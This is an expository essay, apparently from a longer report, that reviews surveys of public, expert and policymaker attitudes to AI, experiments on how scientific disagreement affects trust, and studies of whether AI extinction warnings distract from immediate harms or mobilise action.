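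A scientist can be ambivalent about AI without being undecided. She may be sure both that it will speed up drug discovery and that criminals will use it. If a journalist quotes her only on drug discovery, and quotes a colleague who shares both views only on crime, readers may wrongly think the two disagree.

Many members of the public are also ambivalent about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 122%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A politician who sorts voters into supporters and opponents of AI will misunderstand these people, who may want both faster medical research and stricter rules.

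### Where experts and the public agree

Experts and the public both want more regulation of AI. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports that 58% of Pew's public sample and 56% of its experts worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Similar shares (55% and 57%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In a June 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, a plurality of Americans preferred greater regulation of AI and other advanced technologies (Smeltz and El Baz, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*).

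This agreement is real but shallow, because people who want more regulation may want very different rules. One might want labels on fake videos, while another wants to ban superintelligence. Pew also asked its question before Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on safety tests, so people who give the same answer today might want to restore rules that existed in 2024.

Experts and the public also share some worries. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 55% of each group about bias. Only about one in ten in either group thought AI would be good for elections. In the German data, the two groups also mostly agreed on which of the 71 scenarios were better and which were worse (a correlation of 0.86).

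Most of the public and most experts doubt that companies and the government will handle AI well. Among the public, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among experts, the figures were 55% and 53%. Experts at universities were more likely to lack confidence in companies (60%) than those who worked for private businesses (39%). The survey doesn't show why, but company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

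Distrust of AI companies can lead people to support regulation, while distrust of government can lead them to oppose it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest why a person might want strict rules in principle yet oppose any particular agency enforcing them. Republicans in Pew's survey were in roughly this position, since 55% feared too little regulation and 70% doubted the government's ability to regulate well.

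### Whether knowledge explains the gap

In Communications of the ACM, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says O'Donovan's survey found that AI researchers have a deficit model of the public, assuming that people distrust AI because they don't understand it. She disagrees with this assumption and argues that people have nuanced views of what AI could mean for society, which don't depend on knowing the technical details.

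Eom and colleagues found that perceived risk from AI barely varied with education, although the deficit model predicts that people who know more will worry less. The share who chose one of the top two levels of risk to society was 48% among people who had not gone beyond high school, 49% among those with some college education and 48% among those with a four-year degree. Yet support for industry funding of AI research rose from 39% in the least educated group to 61% in the most educated. People with degrees were also somewhat more likely to expect large benefits (28% against 21%). They seem to see more reasons to pursue AI without seeing fewer dangers in it.

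Education is a poor measure of knowledge about AI, because a self-taught programmer may know more about it than a graduate in French. More direct measures give mixed results. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. These findings could be compatible, since someone can trust a chatbot to plan a holiday and still worry about how criminals will use it. But neither study supports the idea that knowledge reliably removes people's worries.

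Many people already understand the main weakness of the AI systems they use. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 74% knew that an AI can be wrong even when its answer is definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Only 18% believed that a well-written prompt always produces the truth. People know less about the systems that others use to make decisions about them. In a British survey of 3,513 adults by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 61% had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Telling the other 82% about this use might well worry them more.

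Some disagreements would remain however much information people had. In Brauner's study, experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (+57 against +46), but they rated this outcome as neutral (+3), while the public rated it as clearly negative (−34). Teaching people how AI works would not close that gap, because the public already expects the job losses. Explaining why the experts saw some benefit in them might help. Perhaps the experts imagined machines doing tedious work while people found better jobs. But someone who expects to lose her own job could accept that economic argument and still object, since the benefits would go to other people.

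People also differ in how exposed they are to a harm. Modhvadia reports that Black and Asian respondents in Britain were much more concerned about specific uses of AI, such as facial recognition in policing. If the police are more likely to stop you because of a false match, you have more reason to object to the technology than an engineer who knows the error rate but will probably never be misidentified. In this case, precise information about whom the errors affect could widen the gap between them.

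Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, though. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% of Americans put AI's risk to society in the top two levels, but only 24% put the risk to themselves that high, so many people are evidently worried on behalf of others. On average, respondents thought about 42% of public debate on AI policy should be about the public's values and 57% about the science, so they did not see the subject as one for experts alone.

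### When the experts are wrong

The deficit model also assumes that the experts are right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

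Events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about once in twelve cases, so one surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad. The specialists also came closer than the superforecasters, which is some evidence that their knowledge helped. But they still underestimated the technology they worked on, and a member of the public who expected faster progress out of ignorance would have been closer to the truth.

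In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues compared experts with the public more directly, by asking 140 British experts and 2,086 other people to predict the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic by the end of the year. Each person gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figures. The experts did better than the public, but their ranges contained the true figures less than half the time. Brauner and colleagues cite the study as a reason not to rely too much on either group's expectations for AI.

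A voter therefore has good reason to give an AI researcher's technical forecasts more weight than her own guesses, but the gap between them isn't a measure of her error. Jobs depend on much more than the technology, so many of the experts Pew surveyed may have been no better able than she was to predict how AI will affect them.

### Trust in AI scientists

People may also discount what experts say because they don't trust them. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The 13 questions covered whether the scientists were credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they corrected their mistakes and whether their work was beneficial. AI scientists had the worst overall rating.

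| Average rating, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit the respondent | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low rating mainly to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. This explanation is plausible, since AI scientists scored worst on that question, but it is incomplete. Scientists in general also scored fairly badly on it, and the gap between the two groups (0.52) was no larger than the gap on shared values and smaller than the gap on trustworthiness (0.59). The gap on competence was only 0.26. Americans seem to think that AI scientists are competent but question whose interests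 they serve, so a researcher who responds by demonstrating technical skill would be addressing a doubt that few people have.

It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind. Many people can name Elon Musk or Sam Altman, but few can name a university AI researcher, so the ratings may partly reflect opinions of technology executives. If so, professors with no product to sell might be more trusted than these averages suggest.

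The ratings did not improve between February 2024 and February 2025, although more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the distrust is more than a passing reaction to something new, but one year is a short test. They also found that political differences over AI scientists were small. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher in 2025. Both parties are still willing to listen to AI researchers, an advantage that climate scientists lack, but this may not last. In YouGov's 2026 poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious, which suggests that opinions of the technology could already be dividing by party and that opinions of the scientists might follow.

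### Policymakers

There is much less evidence about policymakers. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports two surveys of local policymakers, one in 2022 and one in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject. The officials expected both benefits, such as innovation and better infrastructure, and harms, such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Most supported government oversight. Support was more consistent among Democrats, but rose to a majority among Republicans by the second survey. Many said they were not well enough informed or prepared to make decisions about AI.

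Local officials' views on regulation therefore resemble those of both the experts and the public. However, a town council member may have to decide whether the police should buy facial recognition software, but will never vote on whether OpenAI can release a model. The surveys also ended three years before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how officials see those events.

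Members of Congress are harder to survey because they are few and busy, and their staff may fill in the answers for them. People therefore infer their beliefs from speeches and votes, which also reflect party strategy. When Ted Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks and then blocked Mark Warner's bill, he might have doubted the danger, disliked the bill or wanted to deny the other party a success. A confidential survey could help distinguish these motives.

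Little is known about where legislators get their technical advice, or how much of it they use. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote long reports on subjects such as nuclear war and genetic engineering, until a new Republican majority stopped funding it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. In a member's office, one assistant often covers technology along with several other subjects. If that assistant needs a model's safety tests explained by the next morning, a company's lobbyist may be the quickest person to call. This is a reason to worry about company influence, but counting advisers is not a way to measure it, because a legislator can ignore even excellent advice.

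Politicians may also misjudge what voters think. In 2018 the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that candidates for American state legislatures, in both parties, believed their constituents were more conservative than they were. Their study covered issues such as gun control and abortion, but not AI. If politicians make a similar mistake about AI, they may assume that conservative voters oppose regulation, although 55% of Republicans told Pew they feared there would be too little of it.

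## Experiments on scientific disagreement and trust

Surveys show that Americans rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than other scientists, but they don't show whether hearing AI scientists disagree is part of the reason. People who already distrust scientists may pay more attention to their disagreements. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by randomly choosing who hears about a disagreement.

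### The standard design

In a typical experiment, people read one of several versions of a short report on a scientific finding. One version states the finding plainly, another adds that some scientists disagree, and another gives a range, such as a rise in sea level of 7 to 15 centimetres. Readers then rate how much they believe the finding and how much they trust the scientists.

Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, used this design with 2,214 people and reports on climate change, labels for genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery. Some readers learned that scientists disagreed (consensus uncertainty), and others saw a range or a probability (technical uncertainty). The rest read about gaps in the research or were told that any finding might change. Only disagreement reduced belief or credibility, and only in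 the reports on climate change.

The result also depends on what the comparison group reads. That text can leave out any doubt ("the vaccine is safe") or deny it ("scientists are certain the vaccine is safe"), and a hedged version may compare worse with one than with the other. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, found that experimenters had used both kinds of comparison, which makes their results harder to combine.

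### Two reviews of the evidence

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 publications containing 68 experiments on nearly 39,000 people. They listed 17 publications in which consensus uncertainty, meaning disagreement among scientists, had a negative effect, and wrote that no publication had found a positive one. Their table seems to include one exception, a study of electromagnetic fields in which readers rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly after learning of a disagreement. They concluded that ranges and probabilities had either helped or made no difference.

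But "negative effect" covers very different reactions. In seven of the 17 publications, the only negative effect was that readers became less certain or thought the scientists were less certain. A reader who hears that scientists disagree and concludes that the scientists are less certain has understood the report. Only four of the 17 found that the scientists or their message lost credibility.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) instead averaged effect sizes across 43 articles covering nearly 63,000 people. Effect size was measured as *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The table gives the average effects, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

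| What readers learned | Effect on credibility (*d*) | Effect on attitudes (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists or studies disagree | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) |
| The result has a range or a probability | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| Something is still unknown | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.10) |

An effect of −0.12 is small. If 100 people who read the plain report were lined up from least to most favourable towards its claim, the average reader who learned of a disagreement would stand at about the 45th place instead of the 50th. This shift would be too small to notice in one person, but it might matter in a close vote.

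Both reviews found that disagreement can do some harm, but they seem to conflict over ranges, which were harmless in the first and slightly harmful in the second. One reason is that Gustafson and Rice mainly counted how many experiments found a statistically significant effect. Half the studies that Guo and colleagues analysed had 380 participants or fewer, and an experiment with 380 people in two equal groups would detect a true effect of −0.12 only about one time in five. Someone counting significant results would therefore find few, even if every experiment were measuring the same small but real effect.

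The evidence that ranges are harmful is also thin, because the average of −0.15 comes from only three results. But "never done harm" was too strong. One study in the first review found that people who saw a range for a chemical hazard trusted the source more but thought it less expert. Gustafson and Rice coded the experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* as showing harm only from uncertainty expressed in words, but when the experimenters combined four of their own studies, numerical ranges also slightly reduced trust in the numbers (*d* = −0.15).

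This loss of trust is hardly a problem, because people should trust a number a little less when they learn it might be wrong. Losing trust in the person who told them would be worse. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested for this with 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source. An AI researcher who estimates that a model failed in 2% to 19% of cases therefore risks little by reporting the whole range.

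In the second review, the estimates for credibility (−0.08) and attitudes (−0.12) are so close, and their ranges overlap so much, that the true effects could be the same. The figures therefore don't justify concluding that disagreement reduces support for a claim but leaves the scientists' credibility intact. The reviews also covered different studies. Guo and colleagues included experiments from the pandemic, when people had unusually strong reasons to care about uncertain science, and left out 23 articles that did not report enough statistics.

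Dries and colleagues looked only at trust in the source. Across their 28 studies, stating uncertainty had no overall effect on that trust, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws. Their average covers stated uncertainty in general, so it is weaker evidence about disagreement.

### Opposite reactions

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, a report of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety strengthened people's existing views, whether they supported or opposed vaccines. In another, statements about scientists' uncertainty made opponents of genetically modified organisms more willing to accept them.

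Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, offer an explanation. They predicted that people who hear evidence for what they already believe will trust it less if the speaker expresses doubt. A researcher who says AI is "probably" dangerous may sound evasive to someone who is sure that it is, but more reasonable than a researcher who claims to be sure to someone who thinks the danger is nonsense. Expressing doubt could therefore lower trust in one group and raise it in the other, and a survey of the whole audience might show no change.

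Scientists' credibility can also depend on whether they disagree with one another or agree that a question is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues describe research in which experts tended to lose more credibility when half of them said aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. The evidence was equally inconclusive in both cases, but when the experts disagreed, half of them had to be wrong.

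AI researchers who share a doubt could therefore lose less trust by stating it together. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears extinction, says that nobody knows how to estimate its probability, and some researchers who think the risk is low say much the same. But a joint statement of uncertainty would mislead people if half the signatories were privately confident that the danger was real and the rest that it was not.

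### How people explain a dispute

What people conclude from a dispute probably depends on why they think it happened. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts on subjects such as climate change, crime, health and terrorism. People with little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, were the most likely to blame incompetent experts. Those who said they knew more tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated people, and those who did best on reasoning tests, were the most likely to think the world was too complex or random for experts to agree.

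If the same holds for AI, the audience for a debate between Hinton and LeCun may divide into people who think one of them is incompetent, people who think one of them is biased, and people who think the question is hard. Only the last group has little reason to lose trust. But the pattern is a correlation and varies between countries. In an earlier Finnish study of disputes about food additives, educated people were the ones who blamed self-interest, while less educated people thought scientific knowledge was hard to obtain.

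Learning more about science may not do much to change how people explain disagreements between scientists. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, found that these explanations depended more on people's attitudes and general outlook than on their knowledge or reasoning skills. Political ideology and a tendency to believe in conspiracies mattered mostly because they affected how credible people thought science was. People who distrust scientists may readily accept unflattering explanations for their disagreements.

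Where scientists work also affects how people explain disagreements between them. Dieckmann and Johnson describe German experiments in which people were more likely to blame a dispute on the researchers' motives when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. Public debates about AI often pair an industry scientist with an academic. A professor who argues with a company's chief scientist may not realize that many listeners are wondering who pays each of them instead of weighing their evidence.

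### Dissenters without expertise or with an interest

Readers seem better at spotting a lack of expertise than at allowing for a vested interest. For *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 news articles of about 50 words each, based on real findings from *Nature* and *Science*. In each, a scientist announced a finding from her own field and another scientist called it debatable. The experimenters varied whether the critic worked in a relevant field and whether he had something to gain. For example, an ecologist or a microbiologist might question a finding about birds, and a critic of a biomedical finding might work for a university or a producer of weight-loss pills.

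Participants used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate their trust in the scientist who had made the claim. The experimenters tested Australian students, an international online sample and a general Australian sample, each of about 100 people.

| Sample | Trust in the claimant when the dissenter had relevant expertise | Trust when the dissenter did not |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.83 | 6.54 |
| International | 6.03 | 6.55 |
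| Australian | 6.55 | 7.05 |

A dissenter from a relevant field thus lowered the claimant's rating by at least half a point more than a dissenter from an irrelevant one. This is sensible, since an ecologist's doubts about birds are better evidence than a microbiologist's. But readers who scored low on scientific literacy or reasoning gave little weight to the dissenter's field when they rated the claimant.

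Vested interests had much less effect. Students trusted the claimant slightly more when the dissenter had something to gain (6.32 against 6.05), but the other two samples did not. People in the Australian sample noticed the interest and trusted the dissenter a full point less because of it, but their trust in the claimant did not rise, perhaps because they thought the claimant could still be wrong.

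This could be a problem for AI, because many of the people who discuss its risks own shares in AI companies or receive funding to study the dangers. If listeners think a speaker with such an interest is less honest but are still swayed by the doubt he raises, he will do almost as much damage as a disinterested speaker. However, the experimenters mentioned the interests only briefly, in the dissenter's job description, and some were subtler than money, such as having a rival theory.

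Every article in the experiment contained a dissenter, so the results don't show how much dissent itself lowered trust in the claimant. An unqualified dissenter may have lowered it slightly or not at all. To find out, the experimenters would need another group that read the same articles without the dissenting last sentence. The dissent was also polite, whereas researchers who argue about AI on social media often are not.

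### One expert on each side

Journalists can make experts seem more divided than they are by quoting one from each side. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether readers can correct for this if they know the true balance of opinion. He told people how many economists on a panel agreed and disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

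Participants who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists than the others did, even though the comments gave no new information about how many agreed. They were also worse at distinguishing the issues on which nearly all the economists agreed from those that divided them, and less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. Apparently, they found two people's arguments more memorable than the number of economists who agreed.

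In two 2017 experiments on climate change that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, misleading claims about scientific disagreement made people think fewer scientists agreed, but explaining the tactic beforehand could prevent this. This worked because scientists did largely agree, so the claims were misleading. It would be wrong to use the same method to shield people from a real disagreement.

A debate about AI risk with one speaker on each side can mislead in a different way. A programme that pairs someone who expects extinction with someone who puts the risk at zero gives the two camps equal time but leaves out the many researchers whose estimates lie in between. Viewers could reasonably conclude that everyone in the field holds one of these two views. To avoid this, a journalist could include a researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is about 5%.

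### Telling people that scientists agree

Experimenters have also tested the opposite kind of message, which tells people what share of scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. A third of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Another third read this and also that 88% of surveyed experts consider climate change a crisis. The rest read a control message.

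Participants initially guessed, on average, that about 85% of climate scientists agreed. The table shows how the 97% message changed their views, and where its average reader would rank among people who read the control message.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Place among 100 people in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54th |
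| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

The effect was weaker on outcomes less directly tied to the message. People readily corrected their estimate of what scientists think, but this barely changed their own beliefs, and the researchers found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action. A politician who quotes a consensus only once will probably not win many votes for a policy by doing so.

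The message corrected estimates by more than average among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists, largely because their first guesses were further from 97%. This suggests that the message doesn't drive away the people who need it most. But the participants were not typical of their countries. Recruitment relied on social media, 68% of participants had a university degree, and the national samples ranged from 634 Germans to nine people in Lebanon.

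Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to belief, worry or support for action. The researchers suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade people, since even a little dissent can weaken a consensus message. They also mention a simpler explanation, that participants had already guessed about 84% and so learned little from the figure. If the first explanation is right, consensus messages would be much less useful for AI, where researchers are far from 88% agreement about the risk of extinction.

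In 2024 Reed Orchinik and colleagues argued that when Americans hear that climate scientists agree, they change their opinions of the scientists as well as their beliefs about the climate. In a survey experiment with 2,545 people, improved opinions of the scientists, especially of their skill, accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. This figure is less certain than the message's overall effect, because the experimenters assigned the message at random but had to infer that opinions of the scientists changed before beliefs about the climate did.

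If people take agreement as a sign of skill, they may also take disagreement as a sign that nobody in the field knows what they are doing. This would fit Dieckmann's finding that some people attribute disputes to incompetence. The conclusion would be unfair to AI researchers, since highly skilled people can disagree about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Researchers could make people less likely to draw it by explaining what the disagreement is about.

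Gustafson and Rice describe experiments in which Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy question. More agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. This is compatible with the 27-country test, where distrustful people changed their estimates of the consensus, because someone can accept that 98% of scientists agree and take that as proof of collusion.

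### Whether hiding disagreement would backfire

In the experiments, openness about disagreement reduces trust so little on average that scientists have little reason to settle their differences in private and present a united front, though even a small loss might tempt them to. The philosopher Stephen John's view that scientists have no general duty to be open would permit this in some cases, but scientists would also have to consider the harm of being caught.

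The closest evidence comes from experiments in which scientific findings change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement in which a health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When the findings later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start.

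A team led by Eleonore Batteux found the same pattern in Britain. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people read either a confident or an openly uncertain announcement about a vaccine from a government representative, and then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Admitting uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first, and it reduced the loss of trust later. People who had read the confident version also became less willing to have the vaccine.

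Both experiments used invented announcements about vaccines, and neither involved scientists who hid a disagreement. Hiding a disagreement could well damage trust more than overconfidence does, because an overconfident authority may have made an honest mistake, but people who discover that scientists agreed to keep their doubts quiet will know that it was deliberate. Mad cow disease shows how angry people can be after a false reassurance, though nobody can separate that anger from their reaction to the deaths.

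An experiment with three groups could test this. The first group would hear about the disagreement immediately. The second would hear a united message and later learn that the scientists had disagreed. The third would be told the same things as the second, and also that the scientists had agreed to hide their disagreement. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the damage came from the concealment.

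Even without that experiment, a rough calculation shows when hiding a disagreement would lose more trust than admitting it. Suppose that admitting it lowers trust by two points on a 100-point scale, and that being caught hiding it lowers trust by ten. Hiding it is then worse on average if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For AI the chance is close to 100%, because the best-known researchers already contradict one another in public. A company has a better chance of hiding a dispute among its own staff, but several staff have recently resigned and talked about such disputes.

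### How far the results apply to AI

Many of these experiments used subjects on which most scientists agree, such as climate change and the safety of vaccines. Emphasising disagreement on such a subject misleads readers, so experimenters have good reason to count a loss of belief as harm. On AI risk, a report that emphasises disagreement could be accurate. Someone who thought all experts expected a catastrophe, and became less sure after learning that some don't, would be closer to the truth.

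Hearing that experts disagree can also make people more or less worried about AI, depending on what they believed before. A voter who assumes that all experts think AI is safe may become more worried when she hears that some of them fear extinction. In one small study of genetically modified food in Gustafson and Rice's review, disagreement that involved government agencies increased people's sense of risk. An experimenter who reported only the average change in worry could miss both reactions if they cancelled out.

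The texts were also short. Half of those that Guo and colleagues analysed had 123 words or fewer. An experiment that ends after ten minutes can't show what happens over years of news about AI, when a small loss of trust each month could add up to a large one, or people could get used to disagreement and stop reacting to it.

Finally, Dries and colleagues found that most experiments on trust used fictitious communicators. This helps experimenters because participants have no existing opinion of an invented professor, but it makes the results less useful for predicting how people will react to Sam Altman or Elon Musk. Many people already trust or distrust them, and one more disagreement is unlikely to change that. The results probably apply better to a university researcher unknown to the audience. If she says that her colleagues disagree with her and explains why, the experiments suggest that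 most listeners will trust her about as much as they would have otherwise.

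## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Critics of extinction warnings often say that such warnings distract people from the harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers this objection, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on "actual risks". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee likewise said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Experiments can test whether the warnings have this effect, at least on ordinary readers.

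### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people on the survey platform Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five headlines with opening lines, all on the same topic, which was either existential risk, immediate dangers or benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

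Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how significant its impact would be. If headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
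| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six figures for immediate harm are positive, so reading about extinction seems, if anything, to have made people slightly more worried about present dangers. The exception is May's fall of 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the fall was borderline significant, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The two results average to a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so if this kind of distraction exists, it is probably small.

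Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them imagined something milder, or gave every serious harm a score near the top of the scale.

Another limitation of the ratings is that participants could raise their score for one danger without lowering it for any other, whereas distraction involves a trade-off between dangers. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which force a choice, but they based their test on the separate ratings.

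### The attention of legislators and journalists

Legislators face trade-offs that survey respondents don't. If a Senate committee has time for two hearings on AI and uses one for superintelligence, it has only one left for biased welfare algorithms, even if every member is worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts their finding with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

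In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and concluded from her experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The three experiments tested survey respondents, so they can't support that conclusion about Congress or the press.

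The objection also needs more than one step, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out. Critics have to show that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as attracting investment or making technology executives more prominent, and then that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The link to investment is doubtful, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the growing fear of extinction. The article accepts that executives could distract people by promoting self-regulation, and that warnings could too if they are very abstract, concern only future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

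Some members of the public do think the risk of extinction from AI competes with other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities were more important. They often mentioned climate change, so those priorities were not necessarily other harms from AI.

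An experimenter could test the effect on legislators by briefing randomly chosen offices on extinction, then comparing how often those offices and the others ask about job losses or biased algorithms. The press is harder to study because journalists read rival newspapers, so no newspaper can serve as a clean control. The setting has also changed since 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that people outside the laboratories were increasingly hearing the warnings as "a safety alarm". A survey that shows people five headlines is a poor test of how weeks of such news affect them.

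### Which messages people find most compelling

A message can raise concern without making people want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in October 2025 using maximum difference scaling, in which respondents pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, and so typically saw each message about three times.

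Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only relative appeal. Some theme has to come last, even if all six would move people to act, and the experiment had no control group that saw no message. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone signed or wrote anything. Their test could show that abstract risks appealed less than other themes, but not that they "fail to mobilize concern or action", as the paper concluded. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did become more concerned about existential harm after reading about it.

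The results also depend on which messages were tested. One line about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the result for its whole theme. Only three messages covered existential risk, so better-written ones might have changed that result as well. Messages about jobs did well, but focus group participants rarely connected losing work to politics. They cared about it but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

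Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a danger. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, all of which have an interest in public campaigns or policy. They say they want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. This is a reason to check their methods, but it doesn't obviously bias them against extinction messages. They take the danger seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

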